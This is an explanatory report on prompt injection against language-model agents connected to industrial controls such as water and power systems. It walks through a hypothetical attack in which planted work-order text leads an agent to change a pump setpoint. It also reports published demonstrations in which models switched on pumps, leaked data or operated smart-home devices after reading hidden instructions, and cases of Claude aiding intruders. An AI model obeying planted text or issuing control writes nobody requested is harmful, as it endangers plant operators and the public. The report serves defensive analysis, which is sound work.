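# Prompt injection against language models in critical infrastructure: why no defence is conclusive, and what logging and red-teaming can do

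## Language models, injected instructions and industrial control systems

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The attacker puts words where the model will read them, and the model follows them instead of the instructions of the people who run or use the system. Suppliers now offer products that connect language models to the software that staff use to monitor and control machinery in power stations, waterworks, railways and factories. An injected instruction there could change a pump's speed or open a circuit breaker, whereas in an office product it might leak an email or produce a false summary. Specialists disagree about the remedy. Some would keep models away from controls altogether, others rely on better training or on fixed limits in the surrounding software, and others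 assume that some attacks will succeed and concentrate on detecting them.

### How a prompt is assembled

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words represented as numbers, and predicts the next one. It adds that token to the sequence and predicts again. Anything the model should take into account must be in this sequence, which developers call the prompt or context.

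In a working application, several parties contribute to the text a language model receives. The organisation that runs the application writes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions describing the task and its limits. The user adds a request. The application then fetches relevant material, such as documents, emails or database records, and adds it to the input. At an imaginary water utility, an assistant for engineers might receive an instruction to help with pump maintenance, then an engineer's question about a particular pump, then the text of last month's work orders, some of which an outside contractor typed.

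Ordinary software handles mixtures of commands and data by keeping the two apart. In SQL injection, an old attack, the contents of a web form end up inside a database command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database cannot execute the contents. Willison (2022), a software developer, proposed the term "prompt injection" by analogy in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He published the post on 12 September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation made OpenAI's GPT-3 model print something else instead of a translation. Willison pointed out that people were building products on GPT-3 by joining strings of text together, and he hoped for an interface that would accept instructions and data as separate inputs. By April 2023 he had added a note to the post saying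 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

The difficulty is that a model has only one operation, predicting the next token, and applies it to everything in its input, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine, by contrast, executes instructions and stores data as separate operations. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also traces many security weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

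Developers of current models use special tags to mark whether text comes from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier output, and they train the model to give some of these sources more authority than others. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as the text, and their influence depends on what the model has learned.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much role tags affect the way a model represents text. The researchers wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five role tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model. The model's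 reasoning passages received an average probability of 85% of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as coming from the user. The way a passage was written affected its classification far more than its tag did.

One gardening conversation is limited evidence, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. They also studied 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers showed least confusion about the source of the text to 70% where they showed most. This is a correlation, and other causes may contribute, but it is still good evidence that a role tag does not work like an operating system permission, which applies whatever the file contains. People disagree about whether training could ever make the tags dependable, and David C is among those who doubt it.

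### From text to action

A model that only produces text can mislead a reader, but an agent can do more because it runs in a loop with tools. The surrounding software gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it accepts. The model reads the context and produces a tool call, such as a request for the last 24 hours of readings from a certain tank. Ordinary software carries out the call under its own credentials and adds the reply to the context. The model then reads the longer context and either calls another tool or gives an answer. The loop continues until the task is done or the software reaches its step limit.

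Some agents also keep a memory between sessions, and some start work on a trigger, without anyone prompting them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* mentions both features. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from four other countries published this guidance in May 2026.

The model only requests actions, and the software that receives a request can check or refuse it. Each tool's reply is added to the same undivided sequence of text, so something the model reads at one step can shape the action it requests at the next. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate weaknesses that compound each other. Joining all sources into one context removes the record of where each piece came from and how far it should be trusted, and tools then turn what would have been a wrong sentence into a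 wrong action.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types the overriding instruction into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs no access to the application. They plant text in a source that it is likely to retrieve, such as a public web page or an email, and another person's request causes the application to retrieve it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues) introduced the idea in February 2023 and demonstrated working attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built for the paper with GPT-4. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant who hides an instruction in their CV to approve the job application.

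Indirect prompt injection is the greater worry for industrial plants. Only a few people, all known by name, are allowed to type into a control-room system, but the documents it might read come from suppliers, contractors, customers and other machines.

Willison's post *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) distinguishes two attacks that people often confuse. Jailbreaking tries to defeat a model's safety training, usually to make it produce something its maker has forbidden, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. The two can overlap, since injected text may itself contain a jailbreak, as NIST notes. The difference matters at a waterworks. An instruction to run a pump at full speed contains nothing forbidden, and staff give it on ordinary working days, so even a model with flawless training against dangerous requests would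 have no grounds to refuse it. Whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it, which the model has trouble tracking.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that turned customers' code into something the machine could run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing file.

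Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler held authority from both the company and the customer, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. No line of its code was wrong. He proposed giving the compiler a separate "capability" for each file, an unforgeable reference that both identifies the file and permits writing to it. The compiler could then write the customer's output only where the customer was entitled to write.

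An agent in a utility is in a similar position to the compiler, because it holds the utility's permissions and processes text from people who have none. If planted text leads it to make a tool call, the call carries valid credentials and looks like a legitimate command to the control system. But the compiler took in a customer's file name at one fixed place in its code, which engineers could fix. In a language model, any sentence of the input might influence any part of the output, which is why David C calls these systems "inherently confusable". Hardy's remedy can still be used outside the model to decide which permissions the surrounding software will attach to a call.

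### Operational technology and the Purdue Model

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes, as distinct from office information technology (IT). The two are usually mapped with the Purdue Model, which arranges a company's systems in levels by their distance from the machinery. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cyber security agency CISA with eight partner agencies, uses the model to show where different kinds of AI usually appear. The middle column here gives examples from a waterworks.

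| Level | In a waterworks | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices (sensors, actuators) | Tank level sensor, pump motor, valves | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | The programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that drives the pump | Small predictive models that spot local anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and alarms in the SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition) | Predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble |
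| 3: site-wide supervision | The historian, a database of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Work orders, purchasing, email | Language models and agents for business processes; analysis of OT and IT data |

Measurements travel up these levels and commands travel down. An operator at level 2 typically enters a setpoint, the target value for a speed or a pressure, and the PLC at level 1 adjusts the equipment to hold it. Companies put firewalls between the levels, and the strictest separation is between the plant and the business network.

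The main reason OT has different priorities from an office network is that it can cause physical harm. CISA reserves the word "safety" for physical safety, because these systems control dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic and can injure people. Controllers also often stay in service for decades, many of them follow any well-formed command that reaches them over the plant network, and an update may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Taking a suspect machine offline is a sensible first response to an attack in an office, but at a pumping station it may cut off the water.

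A PLC must also finish each cycle of reading inputs and setting outputs on schedule, many times a second. A language model commonly takes seconds to answer, and it may answer the same question differently the next time because its engineers usually build in some randomness. Even a model that can only read data may cause problems. In *AI Powered OT DevOps*, slides from the industrial software company AVEVA, Hawkes (2026) warns that a model's repeated queries could quickly overwhelm a working historian.

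Many physical actions cannot be undone the way an administrator can restore a deleted database from a backup. Nobody can recover treated water that has overflowed a tank, or a chemical dose that has entered the mains. Engineers therefore add safety interlocks, which work independently of the normal controls and force the process into a safe state when it crosses a limit.

### Where language models are in use or on sale

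How much an injected instruction can do in an industrial plant depends on what the model is permitted to do. A model with read access can retrieve and summarise readings and documents. An advisory model recommends actions, and a person decides whether to take them. A model with write access has a tool that changes something in the plant, such as a setpoint, an alarm limit or a controller's configuration. Suppliers often use the word "copilot" for all three without distinguishing them.

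Veolia, the French water, waste and energy company, is the clearest public case of a large operator using a language model over plant data. Its system, Talk to My Plant, uses models from the French developer Mistral AI. Operators, engineers and contract managers ask it questions in everyday language and receive answers and recommendations based on the plant's data. *The Intelligent Ecosystem* (Stock, 2025), an article on Veolia's AI strategy, reports that the company was testing the system at twelve pilot sites in France, the United Kingdom, Taiwan and elsewhere. This is a small start for a company that, by its own count, manages more than 3,800 drinking-water plants. The system reads data and gives advice, but the stated goal is for plants to perform autonomous actions under human supervision. In April 2026, Mistral AI's *Veolia is enhancing operational efficiency and transparency with AI*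 (2026) still described the product as a way to "co-pilot" plants by conversation.

Veolia also has AI that writes to controls, but the two systems Stock lists are not language models. One predicts the load on a wastewater plant and sends instructions to its PLCs in real time. The other uses deep learning to calculate PLC setpoints for medium-sized plants, with savings of 5% to 15% on electricity. A program that takes in only flow rates and oxygen levels is vulnerable to false readings but not to prompt injection in the strict sense, because it reads no text. The danger of prompt injection arises when one system both reads free text and writes to controls.

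Suppliers of control software are building the connections that would make such systems easy to assemble. Most of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a language model discover and call tools in other programs. The slides by Hawkes, from an AVEVA event in Milan in May 2026, show a model linked through MCP to AVEVA's historian and SCADA products. Plant staff would use it to query live and historical data and look for the causes of faults. Developers would use it to generate, convert or update SCADA screens and the configuration of data points, and administrators would use it to plan upgrades. Some of this is still only an idea. Hawkes says AI could not replace the person in the control room who checks that the screens match the signals from the field, but suggests that it could make a first pass and direct that person to the discrepancies.

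Inductive Automation makes Ignition, a widely used platform for building SCADA systems. It announced an MCP module for Ignition in September 2025 (Inductive Automation, 2025) and released an early version, free but unsupported, in February 2026. Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early Access* explains that the module contains no tools of its own. Customers write scripts and choose which ones the model can call. The engineer at each site therefore decides whether a connected model can only read a tank level or can also change a setpoint. The company plans a full release, with some ready-made tools, for February 2027. A small supplier, nodeblue-ai, already publishes its own Ignition connector, which includes a tool for writing live values that is switched off by default.

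In the survey people filled in to download the Ignition module, about three quarters described themselves as controls or automation engineers, and roughly 80% meant to use it for project development, such as writing scripts and building operators' screens. Engineering copilots of this sort do not fit neatly into the categories of reading, advising or writing. They do not operate equipment directly, but a screen or script they draft may later determine what an operator sees or what a button does.

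In December 2025 CISA wrote that language models typically belong to levels 4 and 5 and, if they use plant data at all, work on data exported from the plant. That is still a fair account of most published deployments. However, the AVEVA and Ignition connectors attach to software at levels 2 and 3, which ordinarily sends commands to the controllers below. Nobody has published a count of the sites that have given a language model a write tool. ASD's ACSC says only in general terms that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure.

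### An example: the pump and the tank

The imaginary water utility has gone that far. Its assistant is an agent with three tools, which let it read work orders, read the process history, and write the speed setpoint of the pump that fills a storage tank. The utility's staff and outside contractors write the work orders in free text. The work orders are on the business network and the PLC that controls the pump is at level 1, so the agent spans nearly the whole of the Purdue Model. Without the write tool, the assistant could still recommend a speed, but an operator would have to enter it.

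The tank is 70% full. With the pump at full speed, the level rises by one percentage point a minute. Fifteen minutes after the pump reaches full speed, the level is 85% and an alarm sounds in the control room. At twenty minutes, the level is 90% and a safety interlock stops the pump, whatever the setpoint. The interlock works independently of the PLC and the SCADA system, and none of the assistant's tools can reach it. Operators who first learn of the rising level from the alarm have five minutes to act before the interlock stops the pump. If the interlock failed, the tank would be full at thirty minutes.

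## How planted text can reach a pump or a breaker

An attack on the example utility could start with a service report that a contractor submits through a web form and the work-order system stores. Suppose the report gives an honest account of a bearing replacement, followed by a passage addressed to the assistant that calls for the pump to run at full speed. The passage might come from the contractor, a thief with the contractor's password, or someone who supplied a document that the contractor pasted in, and none of them needs an account on the control system.

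### The attack, component by component

First, the work-order system accepts the report because the contractor is logged in and the form is complete. It cannot assess the instructions in the text. The text then has no effect, possibly for weeks, until someone asks a question that retrieves it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which divides such attacks into stages, describes an attack through calendar entries that also depends on a user's question. The planted text can take effect whenever the user asks about their calendar, though it does not always do so.

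An engineer asks the assistant which jobs are open on the pump. The model correctly calls the work-order tool, which returns every matching record from the database, including the contractor's. The contractor's words reach the model as the reply of an internal system, and unless the tool's developers have labelled each record with its author, nothing in the context shows that an outsider wrote them.

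The model may then list the open jobs. The attack succeeds if the model instead treats the contractor's passage as an instruction and produces a call to the setpoint tool. In that case, it has relied on how much the text itself reads like something it should act on.

The assistant, now a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, sends the call to a gateway, the software that connects the assistant's tools to the SCADA system. Before forwarding a call, the gateway checks that the assistant's credentials are valid and that the requested speed is within the pump's range. This call passes both checks. It gives the gateway the name of a setpoint and a number, but no information about the sentence that led to them.

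The SCADA system passes the new setpoint to the PLC in the same form as an operator's entry. The PLC relies on the plant network to keep out unauthorised commands, so it carries out the well-formed command it receives, and the motor speeds up.

Meanwhile the engineer reads an accurate list of open jobs. Eventually the alarm sounds in the control room, and if nobody intervenes, the interlock stops the pump. The logs would show a permitted write by an authorised program. Operators have less time with a circuit breaker, because it opens within a fraction of a second of the command. They may learn of the attack only when customers lose power.

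Everything except the model works normally, so the outcome depends on a single prediction by the model. A utility could also require a person to confirm each write, but people who confirm dozens of harmless requests a day tend to stop reading them.

### Entry routes at an industrial site

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents (2026)* lists web pages, emails, documents, database records and the replies of other programs as sources that can carry planted text. Such text can reach a model at an industrial site by several routes.

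| Route | Who can put text there | When a model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Free text in work orders and alarm records | Staff, contractors, sometimes customers reporting a fault | When someone asks about the equipment or the alarm |
| Vendor manuals | The supplier, or anyone able to alter the file on its way | When the assistant looks up a procedure |
| Email and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | When someone asks for a summary |
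| Tool descriptions | The developer of the connector | When the agent loads its tools, before it opens any document |
| Replies from other agents | Whoever wrote the text that the other agent read | When one agent passes its results to another |
| Logs | Any person or device whose input the software records | When someone asks the model to explain a fault |

The best-studied parallel to the work-order system is GitHub, the site where developers share code. Anyone with an account can file a bug report there, and many projects now use agents to sort the reports. Some of these agents can run commands or change the code. Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that strangers write the reports and the maintainers' agents read them. A utility's work-order system has the same arrangement, except that fewer people write to it and the utility knows them better.

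Manuals and tool descriptions are harder to tamper with, but one alteration at a supplier could reach all of its customers. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution (2026)*, a study of MCP, says that agents using it often treat retrieved content as an authoritative part of their task. Treating a pump manual this way is reasonable only if nobody has altered it.

When agents exchange text, planted text that reaches one can reach the others. Nakibly and Babo found that projects on GitHub increasingly coordinate their agents through hidden notes in public comments. In ten projects, 47 of these notes recorded approvals or bypassed checks, and anyone able to comment could forge one. Agents that left each other notes in a utility's work orders would have the same weakness.

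Software logs often record what people have typed, including the user name in a failed login, so an attacker could plant text in them. Logs are easy to overlook because engineers think of them as machine output. A model may read them when looking for the causes of faults, which AVEVA proposes as one use for a model connected to plant data.

### Wrong commands, false advice and leaks

The damage a wrong command does depends on the process and on what the interlocks cover. The interlock on the example tank prevents an overflow, but it does so by stopping the pump. It would not help if the planted text led to a pump speed too low to meet demand, because the tank would slowly empty and the level would never reach 90%.

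An assistant can give false advice even if it has no write tool. When the alarm sounds, an operator might ask it whether the level reading is correct. If the assistant wrongly says the sensor is faulty, the operator could lose the five minutes before the interlock acts. An advisory system like Veolia's, which cannot send commands, could still give wrong advice if an outsider's text reached it. The operator can check that advice against other instruments, but the gateway in the example never checks a command this way.

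A leak requires a way out of the network, such as a tool that sends email or opens web pages. Work orders and manuals include controller makes, network layouts and sometimes passwords, which would help an intruder who planned to attack the plant later by ordinary means.

### Two demonstrations on a mock control system

*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, a July 2025 post by the security blogger veganmosfet, showed most of this chain working. In the demonstration, Anthropic's Claude desktop application, running the Sonnet 4 model, used a freely available MCP connector for WinCC, a Siemens SCADA product. The connector had tools for reading and writing control values, and veganmosfet attached it to a simple imitation of WinCC.

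The user asked Claude to summarise a PDF attached to an email. The PDF looked to a human reader like a request for a salary review, but it contained a hidden instruction. Claude produced a normal summary, then called the connector's write tool and switched on a pump in the mock system. According to veganmosfet, the connector had no bug, and the fault lay in the design of agents.

The post describes the test through a fictional story about a factory where the pump damaged several machines. The test involved no real equipment. The user had already chosen to accept every write request from this tool, so the application did not ask for confirmation. Without this standing approval, the attack would have required the user to click to approve a write after asking only for a summary.

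*Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, a November 2025 follow-up by veganmosfet, compared six models. This time the agent was a short program that could fetch web pages and list, read and set a few values in a mock SCADA system. The user asked it to fetch or summarise a page containing invisible text. All six models switched on the pump. They ranged from a version of Qwen3 small enough to run on a laptop to OpenAI's GPT-5, at the time a leading commercial model.

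The same planted text worked on all four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. For GPT-4o, veganmosfet used a different text, and GPT-5 took noticeably more effort. The system prompt told the models to prefer safe, read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else, and the write tool's description warned that it controlled real industrial equipment. Neither prevented the write in the runs veganmosfet published.

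In the GPT-4o run, the planted text gave the pump's new value in the wrong format, and the model worked out the right format. This matters for industrial plants because an agent with access to the system can fill in details that someone attacking a controller directly would have to get right.

These experiments show that the attack is possible, but they give little evidence of how likely it is to work. They come from one researcher, and neither post reports how many attempts failed. The second agent had no permission checks, as veganmosfet warns readers. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and a utility buying a system now would probably use a newer one.

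### Flaws in widely used products

Researchers have demonstrated similar chains in products with many users. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can search a company's emails and files. Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee an email containing planted instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question about company business, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. Its answer then causes the employee's software to send confidential data to the attacker, without anybody clicking anything.

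Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and knew of no customers attacked through it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems (2026)* notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that was open to attack until it was fixed in August 2025. ShadowLeak sent data out from the provider's servers, so monitoring on the victim's computers might have shown nothing.

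The closest published case to an attack on physical controls took place in a home. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, planted text in the titles of calendar invitations. When the user asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events, the assistant read the titles. Later in the same conversation, it opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights, depending on the invitation. The steps match those at the waterworks, with the calendar in place of the work-order system and a home-automation service in place of the gateway.

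Google had taken precautions against one agent triggering another. The calendar agent kept its context private, and only a central model, the orchestrator, could start the agent that controlled the home. But the orchestrator needed the calendar agent's output to answer the user, and the planted text was in that output. An industrial plant that separates its document-reading agent from its control agent would have the same problem if it let free text pass between them.

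Nassi and colleagues tested only their own accounts and devices, and reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google responded by adding confirmations for sensitive actions, handling web links more strictly and improving its detection of injected text. On their own scale, the researchers rated most of the threats they analysed as high or critical risk, and they judge that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

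### Attempts found in the wild

Injected instructions appear on thousands of public web pages, but few are serious attacks. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387. The largest group was meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce rubbish. Thousands more were meant to protect a site's content or detect automated visitors. About 1,500 promoted a product, source or job candidate, and only 13 were meant to extract data.

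The researchers also tested the injections on 13 models tasked with summarising web pages. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. But the search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed a carefully worded attack on a particular target.

Google scanned several snapshots of the public web and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no absolute numbers. Most of what it found looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners, and it saw little sign of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) nevertheless warns US state and local governments, citing public reporting, that attackers are testing prompt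 injection to steal information and gain access to systems.

Some attackers already use planted text to try to make money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two such campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. One used fake software documentation to persuade coding agents to buy a worthless $3 licence key, and 4 of the 26 models that Zscaler tested paid. The other promoted an imitation of a cryptocurrency site. Two models judged the imitation genuine, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison. An assistant in a control room might resist false advice better if it could compare a document with live readings, although nobody appears to have tested this.

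The GitHub study is a better guide to a utility's exposure, because the agents there hold real privileges. Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, mostly from August 2025 to September 2026, and looked for text that agents receive but people cannot see on the page. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or one in about 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the agents that maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run automated tests. One in five attacks included the names of the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project first.

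In one July 2026 case, an ordinary-looking bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project contained hidden text meant to make the project's agent expose its access token. Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, but none after the researchers removed the hidden comments. A contractor's report in plain, visible text would have no hidden comments to remove, and the study did not look for attacks of that kind.

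GitHub's attack rate is an average over a huge public site, so it is a poor guide to the risk for a waterworks that somebody has chosen as a target. At that rate, a utility with 5,000 work orders a year would wait more than 600 years for its first attack. The more worrying finding is that some attackers study an agent's tools before writing to it.

### Physical disruption and AI-assisted hacking

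As of early December 2026, there is no public case of a prompt injection physically disrupting a power, water, transport or industrial system. One likely reason is that few sites seem to have given a language model a write tool. Operators might also not recognise such an attack, because the command would carry valid credentials and the planted text could be in a record that nobody connects with the pump. The public record cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

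Ordinary intrusions cause physical damage too. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a review by the security company Kaspersky of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder switched refrigeration valves to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Most of the other incidents involved phishing, backdoors or ransomware. In the few that reached machinery, the outcome depended on whether the attacker understood the plant.

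Attackers are starting to get some of that understanding from AI, but mostly through AI-assisted hacking rather than prompt injection. In AI-assisted hacking, attackers instruct a model directly as their own assistant, and the victim need not use AI at all. This kind of attack is much better documented than prompt injection against infrastructure.

The clearest case is a January 2026 intrusion at the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico. It was part of a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. The attackers broke into the office network and used Claude to explore it. *AI in the Breach*, a report from the industrial security company Dragos, describes how Claude found a server linking the office network to the industrial systems and recognised what it was without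 prior briefing on industrial control. Claude also studied the supplier's documentation and generated likely passwords, but the attackers failed to get into the operational network, as Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* reports.

In August 2026, US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools against Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

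Laboratory tests support the same conclusion. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to help adapt an attack from one model of WAGO controller to another, and accidentally destroyed hardware. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) notes that the work still needed significant human guidance. In October, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported on tests of ten unnamed models by another company, Frenos. Three of the models produced successful plans for attacking industrial systems in roughly 90% of attempts. The plans were based on information that the researchers supplied, and the models did not carry them out.

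The two threats call for different defences. Removing every language model from a plant would end prompt injection there but would not stop an attacker who brings their own model. The two threats can also combine. The Monterrey attackers controlled part of the office network but could not reach the controls from there. At the example utility, an intruder in the same position could edit a work order and wait for the assistant to read it, because the assistant already has access to both the office network and the controls.

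## The view that the weakness cannot be removed, so models should be kept away from controls

The strictest view of prompt injection starts from the claim that nobody can remove the weakness. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never have a proper fix of the kind that SQL injection has. He concluded that organisations should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The controls of a power station or a waterworks are an obvious candidate for such a system.

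### Why programmers could cure SQL injection

Suppose the example utility has a web page where staff type a pump's name to see its work orders. A programmer can pass the name to the database in two ways:

```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM work_orders WHERE pump = '" + name + "'")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM work_orders WHERE pump = ?", [name])
```

The first line pastes the name into the command before the database receives the command. If someone types a quotation mark in the name field, the database treats it as the end of the name and whatever follows as more of the command. The second line is a parameterised query. The database parses the command with a question mark in place of the name, which fixes what the command will do, and then takes the name as a value to compare with pump names. A "name" full of SQL commands matches no pump, so the search finds nothing.

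Other old flaws have similar fixes. David C mentions an ARM processor feature that tags memory with its purpose and enforces the tags. These fixes work because the machine never has to interpret the data, but a language model is useful because it interprets what it reads. The engineer who asks about open jobs wants the contractor's report to influence the answer, and the same process can let the report influence a tool call. Detecting injections, training models to prioritise instructions and marking text as data can all help, but in David C's view they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one.

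Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but David C argues that they cannot repair an inherently confusable one. He says they should therefore plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the model's tools. The example utility would have to assume that any contractor who can submit a report can also set the pump's speed. David C likes a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. After reading the contractor's report, the assistant could do only what the contractor may do, which does not include controlling the pump.

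He also compares prompt injection to the SQL injection attacks that peaked around 2010, when databases were already at the core of many websites and few sites were protected, even though a cure was available. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among that decade's victims. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build generative AI into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection, which has no known cure.

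The argument is stronger for a plant than for an office, because many physical actions are irreversible. Keeping the model away from controls is also easy to verify, since an engineer can read an assistant's configuration to check that it has no write tool. Nobody can confirm how a model will respond to every text it might read.

### Does it follow that nobody can build a boundary?

David C limits the claim to "current" models. Those models have no boundary between instructions and data, but this does not show that every future design must lack one. Computer memory once had the same problem. Most computers keep program code and data in one memory, and for decades attackers used buffer overflows to make machines run data as code. In 2003 the chip maker AMD introduced a way to mark memory in hardware so that the processor would not run its contents as code. Attackers responded by reusing code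 already in the program, and engineers added further defences.

This history comes from *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026). The three independent researchers also argue mathematically that models of the current design can never fully prevent prompt injection.

They begin with the question of whether a model can tell who wrote a piece of text. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the word "pump" has the same embedding whether an operator or a contractor typed it. Imagine a classifier that receives one internal representation and must decide whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve is

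error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two kinds of representation. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best classifier would be wrong 5% of the time, and the error would be zero only if TV were 1.

Attention, the mechanism through which a model combines information from different tokens, carries untrusted text into the computation that selects a tool call. A model that blocked that text completely could not answer questions about it. Training covers a finite number of wordings, but people can write the same thing in endless ways, so good behaviour on the training examples cannot guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

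The result is weaker than it first appears, because the last step of the proof shows only that training gives no guarantee. The argument then concludes, without justification, that a successful attack exists. The security property that Pant and colleagues study also suits a waterworks poorly. It requires a model's decisions about tools to stay the same when untrusted text changes its form but not its meaning, so a model that obeyed every contractor, however they phrased the request, would pass.

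Pant and colleagues also exempt from their argument any design that enforces separation, for example by processing trusted and untrusted text in different parts of the model or by letting outside software decide on tool calls. Their argument is therefore a reason to build such designs, and they name one early attempt.

### Models that represent instructions and data separately

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) made that attempt in *ASIDE*, a method that gives each token two possible embeddings. A token in an instruction keeps its usual embedding, and the same token in data has that embedding rotated by 90 degrees. Software outside the model applies the rotation according to where the text came from, so an attacker cannot change it by typing a false tag.

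The researchers converted six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the first case and ignored it in the second. The converted models scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than the same models with ordinary embeddings. The success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

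In one of the converted models, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instructions from data, starting at the first layer, yet some attacks still succeeded. Information about the source was available inside the model, but nothing guaranteed that the model would use it. Zverev and colleagues also tested only single exchanges, with no tools.

A newer method changes how the model distributes its attention. Each layer of a model contains many attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds gates that multiply these weights by a number between 0 and 1, depending on whether the token comes from a trusted source. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the engineer's question and the contractor's passage. With gates of 1 and 0.1, the passage's share of the head's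 attention falls from 50% to about 9%. Each head learns its own gates, and a minority learn to give more weight to untrusted text, so the model can still read the report. In gpt-oss-20b, the method trains only 18,432 numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

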